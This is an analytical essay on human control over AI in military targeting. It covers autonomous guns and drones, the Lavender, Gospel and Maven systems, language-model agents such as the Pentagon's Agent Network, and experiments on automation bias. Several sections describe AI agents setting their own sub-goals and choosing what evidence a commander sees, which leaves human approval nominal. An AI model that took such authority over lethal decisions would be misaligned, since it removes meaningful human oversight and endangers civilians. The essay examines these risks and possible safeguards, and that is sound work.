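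Accounts conflict on who decides to fire Allen Control Systems' Bullfrog gun. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, the company says that the gun presents each target to an operator for approval, which would put a human in the loop. The defence publisher Janes calls the system fully autonomous with a human on the loop, meaning that it could fire unless somebody stopped it. The company markets the Bullfrog as an "autonomous weapon system", but a gun whose operator approves every target would not meet the US definition of that term. The company may use the term because it helps sales, or the gun may have more than one mode, with each account describing a different one.

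The kinds of target the gun can engage matter as well as how autonomously it operates. Company footage shows it switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and the company confirms that the gun can identify and target people. The company says that "robust software protections" prevent fully autonomous attacks on them. If software keeps the operator in the decision, a later version could presumably remove the operator without visibly changing the gun.

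### Jamming, speed and too few operators

Armed forces give several military reasons for autonomy in weapons. Most of these reasons support letting a weapon finish an attack on its own, but fewer support letting it choose the target.

Jamming is the reason Ukrainian pilots mention most often for making drones more autonomous. Where jammers protect only the area close to a valuable vehicle, the pilot can see and choose the vehicle before the link fails, so the drone needs software only to guide it through the final approach. The same software works when hills or buildings block the signal during the final descent. Choosing a fixed target such as a refinery doesn't require a radio link, because planners can do it in advance. Some forces have avoided jamming altogether by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee,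 told Euromaidan Press that this had proved far more effective than AI.

That leaves mobile targets in places that no link or cable reaches. If jamming covers the whole front, or a launcher is in a forest 100 kilometres behind it, no pilot will see the target in time to choose it. The force must then either let the weapon find and choose its own target or give up the attack. This is a real military need, but it covers far fewer cases than a general appeal to jamming suggests.

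The argument from speed also covers several situations. Ukrainian pilots contend with a signal delay of two to three seconds, long enough for a fast vehicle to leave the spot they are steering at. Final guidance solves this without the weapon having to choose a target. A missile skimming towards a ship may leave the crew only seconds to respond, and if several arrive together, nobody can approve each shot. The weapon then does have to choose, mostly among objects with nobody inside, although Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft after mistaking them for missiles. Slow drones are an intermediate case. If the Bullfrog's maker is right that an operator approves each target, a gun can defend against at least some of them without choosing its own targets.

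In an attack, much of the delay comes from headquarters. A crew watching a launcher that is about to drive off may still be waiting for permission to fire. Letting the munition choose its own target would save time, but a commander can also save time by letting the crew decide.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is the most pressing of these reasons. Its armed forces want to take people out of direct combat, which CSIS calls an existential necessity against a larger enemy. But people who are off the battlefield can still decide when to use force. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, and people steered the machines from a distance.

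Final guidance also lets the same number of pilots attack more targets. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day, and that a force may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. At those rates, the same pilots could attack at least four times as many targets while still choosing each one. This is no longer enough when a commander wants to fly more drones at once than there are people to watch their cameras. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software, hopes that pilots will eventually only have to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. If a force wants one soldier to launch fifty such drones at once, the drones will have to choose their own targets unless that soldier can watch all fifty.

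### Whether switching the weapon on is judgement enough

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept all this and still argue that the commander exercises the necessary judgement by activating the weapon. On their view, she knows what the weapon will search for, where and for how long, and she accepts responsibility for the result. War has always involved such decisions. For example, an artillery officer who shells a wood does not know which soldiers are in it, and the law does not require him to.

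The argument has some legal support. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes Tim McFarland, a law scholar at the University of Queensland, who finds no rule of humanitarian law that necessarily excludes some reliance on machines. Judgement can also be better when it is made earlier, because a commander who sets the limits the day before may have lawyers, maps and a night's sleep, while a pilot with a failing video link has none of these. Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception for judgements that people can spell out fully in advance also applies here.

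The reply is that a person who activates a weapon has decided to strike only what she could foresee would match its target profile in that place and at that time. She can foresee nearly everything that will match the profile when she activates the ship's gun on the open sea. But she can foresee that the munition over the busy road will match launchers and lorries in roughly equal numbers, and no sensible commander would accept that. If she does not know how much traffic the road carries, or how often the software confuses lorries with launchers, she has activated the munition without judging the risk to the lorry drivers.

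A commander needs more knowledge to decide on an attack early and in general terms than to decide on a specific target just before firing. An officer who shells a wood needs to know about that one wood for the few minutes of the shelling, and he can ask an observer to look. A commander who uses a weapon that searches a valley for six hours needs to know who might come near a launcher anywhere in the valley during that time. Yet people often adopt such weapons precisely because they cannot see what is there.

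She can make up for this by narrowing the limits. If she picks an area civilians have left and a period too short for them to return, she may know enough. In April 2026, the chair of the UN talks similarly asked states to ensure that people can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter. Elliot Winter, who wrote the JURIST commentary, goes further and considers it safest always to keep the weapon under an operator's direct control. That would rule out the ship's gun in automatic mode, which seems too strict where the operator could foresee practically everything the gun might hit.

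Target profiles of people are the hardest to defend on this test. A radar can be identified by its emissions, but a fighter and a farmer may look the same to a camera, and a person who is surrendering may look much like one who is not. The State of Palestine warned the UN talks in 2023 that a system might treat every man of military age as a combatant. A commander could clearly foresee that, and activating the system would still be wrong. She has to foresee what a system will do in order to judge whether to use it, but she also has to make that judgement properly.

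Target profiles built with machine learning can change each time the software is retrained, a difficulty that older profiles did not have. Both armies in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognition software on new images from the front. Retraining may well make the software more accurate, but it can also change which objects the software confuses. If a commander learned in June what her drones tend to mistake for a launcher, that knowledge may be out of date by September.

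## Software that finds and ranks targets for people to approve

A person approves or refuses each target that the software proposes, but only after the software has searched the data, picked out one person or vehicle among many, and summarised the reasons for the proposal. An officer can study that summary carefully and still miss a fact that should have stopped the strike, because the software had left it out.

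### How someone becomes a proposal

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a step-by-step map of one fictional strike. It states that advanced militaries already use the AI it describes.

An army is watching a town across the border. Its software scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army tracks the phone of anyone who enters. One phone sends a text in a dialect that the analyst on duty cannot read. No translator is available, so she has to trust the machine translation, which contains the words "launching soon" and triggers an emergency procedure.

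Telecoms records link the phone to a man of 30 called Christo. Another program uses call records, social media and facial recognition to rate residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo is rated 7, and the system treats anyone rated 7 or higher as a member. The analyst can reject the rating, but the emergency procedure gives her three minutes to decide. She sees that about 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts belong to the enemy army, that he phoned its members six times in two weeks, and that street cameras recorded him near one of its bases three times. She skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating. Commanders send a drone, software labels the people loading crates at the centre as men of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike.

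She reasons about Christo, but earlier steps have settled most of what she can conclude. Somebody chose 7 as the cut-off when they could have chosen 8. The translation may be wrong, and because it also started the three-minute clock, a mistake in it would take away the time she needed to catch it. The evidence is also weaker than the number of signs suggests. If Christo's brother is a soldier, that one fact could explain the calls, the shared contacts and the trips past the base, but the file lists them as separate signs and doesn't mention a brother.

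Heidy Khlaaf, a chief AI scientist at AI Now, describes such a system in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as different algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws. If five programs in a chain are each right in 95 per cent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will be right in only about 77 per cent of cases. A later program may catch an earlier mistake, which would improve that figure, but it may also treat the mistake as correct and base its own output on it.

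The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) reports that the system Israel uses to find targets in Lebanon merges phone data and Wi-Fi signals with images from street and security cameras, drone surveillance, government records and social media activity. In February 2026 Israel killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old who acted as a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. His family described him as a former fighter who had moved into administration. Israel said he was working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure. The newspaper attributes the choice of Turmus to an algorithm, though its account relies partly on what an anonymous specialist thinks the drones probably recorded. Phone and camera data cannot settle whether his work made him a lawful target, because somebody has to decide what kind of work counts.

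Somebody also has to decide what the software should treat as suspicious. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts that Human Rights Watch studied Israeli military publications and found methods that could tie someone to an armed group because of whom they knew, which chat groups they were in, or how often they changed their phone or moved house. Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly which data Israel's systems use. In Gaza, people move because bombing has destroyed their homes, and they borrow relatives' phones. A sign that helped to pick out fighters before a war may fit a large part of the population a month into it. The software would then wrongly flag more civilians, even though nobody had changed it.

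### Where the cut-off lies

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a territory has 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 of them fighters. The software scores everyone and lists those above a cut-off.

| What the software flags | Fighters listed | Others listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of fighters, 1% of everyone else | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| 90% of fighters, 3% of everyone else | 27,000 | 29,100 | 52% |
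| 60% of fighters, 0.1% of everyone else (a stricter cut-off) | 18,000 | 970 | 5% |

The lists contain so many mistakes because fighters are rare. A one per cent error rate among the 970,000 adults who are not fighters puts 9,700 of them on the list. With the settings in the top row, the software classifies 98.7 per cent of all adults correctly. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure, although about one in four people on the list is not a fighter.

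Moving from the top row to the stricter cut-off removes 9,000 fighters and 8,730 other people from the list. Anyone who prefers the longer list therefore accepts roughly one more non-fighter on it for every extra fighter. How many innocent people to put at risk is a moral decision that can't be settled with data. It often falls to an engineer or intelligence officer who sets the cut-off in advance and never approves a strike.

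The officer who approves strikes sees one name at a time, so he cannot learn from any single file that a quarter of the list is wrong. His commanders could tell him, and could also give him evidence that the software did not use, such as a report from someone who knows the target. If he has only the calls and contacts that produced the score, he will tend to reach the same conclusion as the software, however long he takes.

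### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known account of such a list is *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Lavender* draws on six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system, also called Lavender, that at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to a summary of the investigation by Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims.

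The officers said that the army had checked a sample from the list, found that about one in ten identifications was wrong, and then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. In the invented population above, 3,700 mistakes would mean a false-flag rate of only 0.4 per cent.

Nobody has independently audited the one-in-ten figure, and it depends on whom the checkers counted as a member. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included civil defence workers. If the checkers also counted these workers as members, they would have marked them as correct identifications, and more than a tenth of the people on the list would be civilians.

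Once the army had approved the list, it did not require officers to find out why the machine had chosen a name or to examine the raw intelligence, according to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024). Officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. One of them said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". This check would stop a strike on a woman whom the system had mistaken for a fighter, but not on a man who had been given a fighter's old phone. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in wartime the army cannot spend scarce staff hours on every junior militant and has to accept some error.

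Two of the officers alleged that early in the war, rules set by people permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior operative. According to The Conversation, another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when men on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families. If these accounts are right, much of the harm to families resulted from a human policy, which the software let the army apply to far more people.

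The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that during the fighting of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". GreatReporter points out that he was comparing how fast the military generated targets, not how many it attacked. It is unclear how much of the increase came from software, because Kochavi was describing a targeting directorate with hundreds of staff. The Gospel reportedly supplied only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war.

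The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, reviewed the 2021 fighting and found a more basic fault: the system had data on targets but not on non-targets, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Software trained that way has few examples of ordinary buildings that look suspicious at first. The institute's vice-president hoped that the military had since corrected this.

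The Israeli military disputes much of the investigation. In June 2024 it said that the Gospel directs analysts towards possible targets, and that analysts must investigate each one independently before an authorised officer approves it. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that appearing in it does not make someone a lawful target. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one.

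Part of this is compatible with what the officers said. Orders may well have required an independent investigation that in practice lasted 20 seconds. But a database that only organises intelligence does not score a population from 1 to 100, so one account must be wrong on that point. The testimony of six insiders is reasonably good evidence of how some units worked in the first weeks of the war, but much weaker evidence of error rates across the army. Records of which files analysts opened, and for how long, would settle much of the disagreement.

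Abraham's investigation also cites a 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, whose pseudonymous author was then commanding Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The author wanted machines to remove a human bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. This makes the 20-second approvals easier to believe, though it does not establish what the army later did.

### The Maven Smart System

The main US system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project set up in 2017 that combined text with feeds from drones, radar and satellites to detect threats and track targets. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

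*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven let 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East and wrote in March 2026 that advanced AI tools could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

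The staffing figure comes from a demonstration and measures how much work a team got through, not how many of the targets were right. Many of the 2,000 were presumably copying coordinates from one system to another, which software can do with no loss of judgement. Others may have remembered that a truck had stopped at a sawmill. A headquarters that replaces both groups has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

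Figures for the speed of whole campaigns are even harder to interpret. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran in 2026, according to Bianet's *How are the US and Israel using artificial intelligence*. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but planners may already have spent months on many of those targets.

An earlier strike shows more clearly how such software can create new decisions for people. In 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He later said that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a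 second review. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If the account is right, the software worked as intended, since there was a vehicle. Someone then had to judge who was in it, a decision nobody would have faced without the software.

Shabibi also studied US strikes in Somalia, where the US introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The rise does not show that Maven caused the harm, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified and other things may have changed at the same time. Airwars reported in March 2026 that the US military has no way of knowing whether particular strikes used AI. The military has not examined the technology used to choose targets when investigating civilian harm, so its investigations could not detect a recurring software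 fault.

Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* that commanders should be able to see the intelligence behind a strike so that they can question the target's identification themselves. Some targeting experts also want software to compare proposed targets automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to examine. This check would supply a fact that an old military database had left out.

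### Agents that decide what to look for

In the systems above, people mostly decide in advance what the software searches for. Davidovic argues that agents built on large language models take over that task too. She concludes that armies that use such agents to merge battlefield data cannot meet the standard of context-appropriate human judgement and control.

An agent of this type combines a language model with tools such as databases and sensors. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary words, and it plans steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats this until it treats the goal as met. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent finds that three cameras have picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and it names the most likely truck. With older software, someone would have had to program that search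 beforehand.

Davidovic starts from four features that make agents useful for this work. Each also transfers some authority to the agent.

| Feature | What makes it useful | What the agent now decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | It sends another sensor when an image is poor, without waiting for an order | When to keep looking and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | It reconciles a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy | What the evidence means and what an instruction requires |
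| Goal-setting | It breaks a broad order into tasks and reorders them as events change | What the commander's intention amounts to in practice |
| Memory | It recalls that a similar radar pattern came before an ambush | Which past cases matter and how much confidence is enough |

Memory makes the agent harder to check. The agent may treat two trucks differently even though they look the same to the officer, and he cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from something relevant in its memory or from a mistake.

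Her next premise is that merging and analysing the data usually determines why a force strikes one target and not another. She also requires that human judgement help to explain the outcome. If the agent has made the choices that matter most, those choices mainly explain the outcome, and the person who signs at the end contributes very little. Her conclusion follows only if no human judgement elsewhere meets this requirement, so she considers three places where it might.

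People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that human intent can become too remote from the outcome. Her reply is persuasive for an agent that freely sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans from memory, but engineers can restrict an agent. For example, they could require it to consult a person before it proposes any vehicle near a house as a target. She argues that a language model would still have to interpret such a rule, yet she later recommends building in parts that no language model interprets. If that is possible, some of the designers' judgement is preserved. The rule would still fail if the agent overlooked the house, unless a separate program checked the map.

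People could also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, but she doubts that anyone could follow so many steps without help from another AI. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, and nobody would be judging whether the truck was a launcher. She is probably right about real-time supervision, but she is less convincing when she extends the point to checks made afterwards. An auditor could take ten of the day's three hundred proposals, open the original images and messages, and look for what the agent had left out. The audit could reveal that the agent tends to confuse trucks with launchers, but it would come too late for anyone already hit by a strike.

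The most common defence of this software is that a person still makes the final decision. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Davidovic replies with the example of a prosecutor who never hears about the alibi. She concludes that reasoning only about data an agent has selected is not human judgement in any substantive sense.

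That goes too far. Commanders have always relied on what their staff selected for them, and an officer who can open the original images may still spot the timber stakes on the truck. The reply would also apply to a program that scores phone records, which selects what the officer sees without a language model, yet she thinks human involvement can reduce some of the risks of simpler target-recognition software. The stronger reason to treat agents differently is that the way they select data can change from one hour to the next. An officer who has worked with the same classifier for a year may know what it tends to miss, but he has less chance of learning that about an agent.

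Davidovic rejects a ban on these agents as unrealistic. She recommends more testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and less reliance on a human signature as a safeguard.

### What the Pentagon has announced

Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US company Anduril. She says no public evidence shows that Lattice is built around a language-model agent, so her argument is about what would happen if a company built such a system and an army used it.

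The Pentagon has since moved in that direction. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a project that will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Tucker's (2026) *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that the agents are meant to "continuously scan" intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds". An agent that scans continuously has initiative in Davidovic's sense, since nobody has to ask it to search a particular valley. Turning what it finds into options also takes interpretation. How far the agents will set their own sub-goals or draw on earlier missions depends on how the contractors build them.

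The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", and an official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Davidovic's objection is consistent with both statements, because it concerns what the agents do before a commander sees any options.

Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting manual without publishing the new version. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" but also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, partly to help combine data (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

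This makes Davidovic's forecast more plausible, but it does not show that an agent already decides which data a commander sees before a strike. Agent Network had not yet undergone testing and operational evaluation when the Pentagon announced it, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Testers could plant evidence against a strike in the data, such as a sawmill's delivery record for a truck that looks like a launcher, and check whether it appears in the options the commander receives.

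## When a person approves without judging

An officer can have the decisive evidence on his screen and full authority to refuse, and still approve a wrong strike. Suppose the software has labelled the truck a launcher, the file contains a clear image of timber stakes along the truck's bed, and the officer approves the strike. His approval does not show why the stakes made no difference. The reason matters because a remedy for one cause may not address another.

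### Four reasons why nobody refuses

A person who approves without judging may have seen the stakes but assumed that the software knew better, which is automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) also counts failures to act because the machine raised no alert as automation bias, such as when an officer never looks at a farmhouse because the software did not flag it.

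He may have had too little time. If the truck was about to drive off and he had thirty seconds, even a complete sceptic might have missed the stakes.

There may have been too many proposals. He could have spent all afternoon on this truck if forty-nine other files had not been waiting.

Or the operator may have felt pressure to keep pace. He could have let the queue grow, but his superiors praise shifts that clear it. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) blames institutions for this, arguing that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether staff treat judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. Kahn and colleagues add that even an unbiased operator could make bad approvals under a standing order to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

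The reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets could have had any of these causes. Kahn and colleagues think the report was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

Superiors could start to separate the causes by giving the officer the same file again without a queue or deadline. If he still approves the strike, he probably either is deferring to the software or does not know what a timber lorry looks like.

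### Fifty proposals an hour

Suppose that software sends one officer 50 proposals an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A real check, in which he opens the original images and looks for reasons to refuse, takes ten minutes, so he can check six an hour and approves the other 44 unread. If five of the 50 are wrong and he can't tell in advance which, the six he checks will contain 0.6 wrong proposals on average. If he catches 80 per cent of those, or about 0.5, he still approves about 4.5 wrong proposals an hour.

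| What changes | Wrong proposals that pass each hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| His checks catch every error | 4.4 |
| A check takes five minutes and works as well | 4.0 |
| The software makes half as many errors | 2.3 |
| Nine officers share the work and check everything | 1.0 |
| He refuses whatever he has not checked | 0.1 |

Making the officer's checks perfect hardly helps, because he never looks at most of the errors. Refusing every unchecked proposal works best, but the force then loses about 40 sound proposals an hour. Few commanders would accept that loss for long, which is why officers face pressure to keep pace.

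He would do better than these figures suggest if he could guess which files were doubtful. He might also do better by looking at all fifty files for 72 seconds each. Six full checks catch about 0.5 errors an hour, and the shorter looks would match that if they caught only one error in ten. That is a low threshold, so an officer who skims may be making sensible use of an hour that is too short to check every file fully.

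Even if all fifty proposals were correct, there would be a different problem. The law permits an attack on a lawful target but does not require one, and armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a hypothetical human-led process that identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. It argues that the larger supply pushes armies towards the limit of what the law allows. The argument is theoretical and not backed by data, but it fits the officer's situation well. With 72 seconds to decide, he will probably check whether the law allows him to strike the truck, and seldom consider whether to hold back anyway.

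### The DASH trials

Fifty an hour is slow by the standards of current software. In 2025 the US Air Force tested software for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first trial, a colonel claimed that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025).

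In the second trial, that summer, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone (Henley, 2025). Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that their accuracy was on par with people's. In the September trial, programs drew up courses of action in tens of seconds, while people had taken minutes or tens of minutes. The best programs also made fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), though in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover.

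Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. Nobody reads 300 options in a battle, so someone or something has to cut them to a few before the battle manager chooses. Some options will also be invalid. The Air Force mentions a case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90. At those rates, 90 of the 300 options would be invalid without the adjustment and fewer than 30 with it.

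The Air Force ran these trials and published most of the results itself, but the claims about speed are easy to believe. Speed and average accuracy do not measure how often a battle manager under time pressure would notice and reject one of the 90 invalid options. A trial could measure that by recording which invalid options people accepted.

### Experiments with the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its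 testing and training, and whether it was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on how much they knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from the AI, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

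The curve is fairly shallow, and few people were at its upper end, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. It also counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the drop to 16 per cent could mean better judgement or stubbornness. Among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice with nearly 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for those who knew less, which favours better judgement as the explanation.

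Deference was much stronger in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a random answer of its own, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

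| | University sample (135 people) | Online sample (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. A machine that looked nothing like a person and gave its opinion in a text box changed 65.1 per cent of answers, almost as many as a humanoid one did.

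These percentages can't be compared directly with Horowitz and Kahn's, which are much lower. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the machine disagreed with the person, while Horowitz and Kahn also counted rounds in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer and so gave no reason to switch.

The drone participants may also have been acting rationally. They had a faint memory of a flickering image, got no feedback on their performance, and in the online sample rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone in that position who believes the robot is usually right should follow it. The experiment shows that people readily assume a machine is competent without having tested it, but not that they would follow it when it contradicts an image of timber stakes that they can look at for as long as they like.

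### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

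The cadets' figure is based on 20 mistakes. The two groups also differed in more than military education. The public came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier. They got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of training at West Point from the effect of what sort of person goes there.

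Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials. These rates are hard to interpret. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, which left the cadet nothing to reject.

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still being tested. In the experiment, this label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An official assurance that a system has passed its tests may therefore increase deference even when the system is wrong.

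The largest experiment on military personnel found evidence that they are reluctant to rely on software, contrary to the usual fear that they trust it too much. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of this reluctance, known as algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust software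 too much, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

Comparing two sources in this way measures how willing people are to approve proposals, not how well they catch mistakes. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of proposals from analysts and 70 per cent from software, but only half of each are sound. The officers would be more reluctant to approve the software's proposals than the analysts', yet would still approve far too many of them. The study is good evidence against the claim that soldiers trust a machine simply because it is a machine, but weaker evidence about whether an officer reviewing his fortieth file in an hour would catch a mistake.

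Advice can also change a moral choice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then asked the cadets how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. Most of them changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer because they were asked again. But if the effect is real, software that ranks options can influence how people weigh lives as well as how they identify a truck.

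Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a more senior group of officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI. Their answers help show what they think they value, though they may behave differently late at night with a queue of decisions waiting.

Students and online volunteers are probably a fair guide to how people treat a confident adviser when they are unsure of themselves, but not to how often trained officers would make the same mistake. Officers could make it less often, since they know the job better and should be harder to sway. They could also make it more often, because Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. An experiment with ten rounds and advice that is often wrong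 cannot reproduce the effect of watching a system be right for six months.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. The battery's software had classified the returning jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery had received no friend-or-foe reply from it. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

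The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate these findings when they write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

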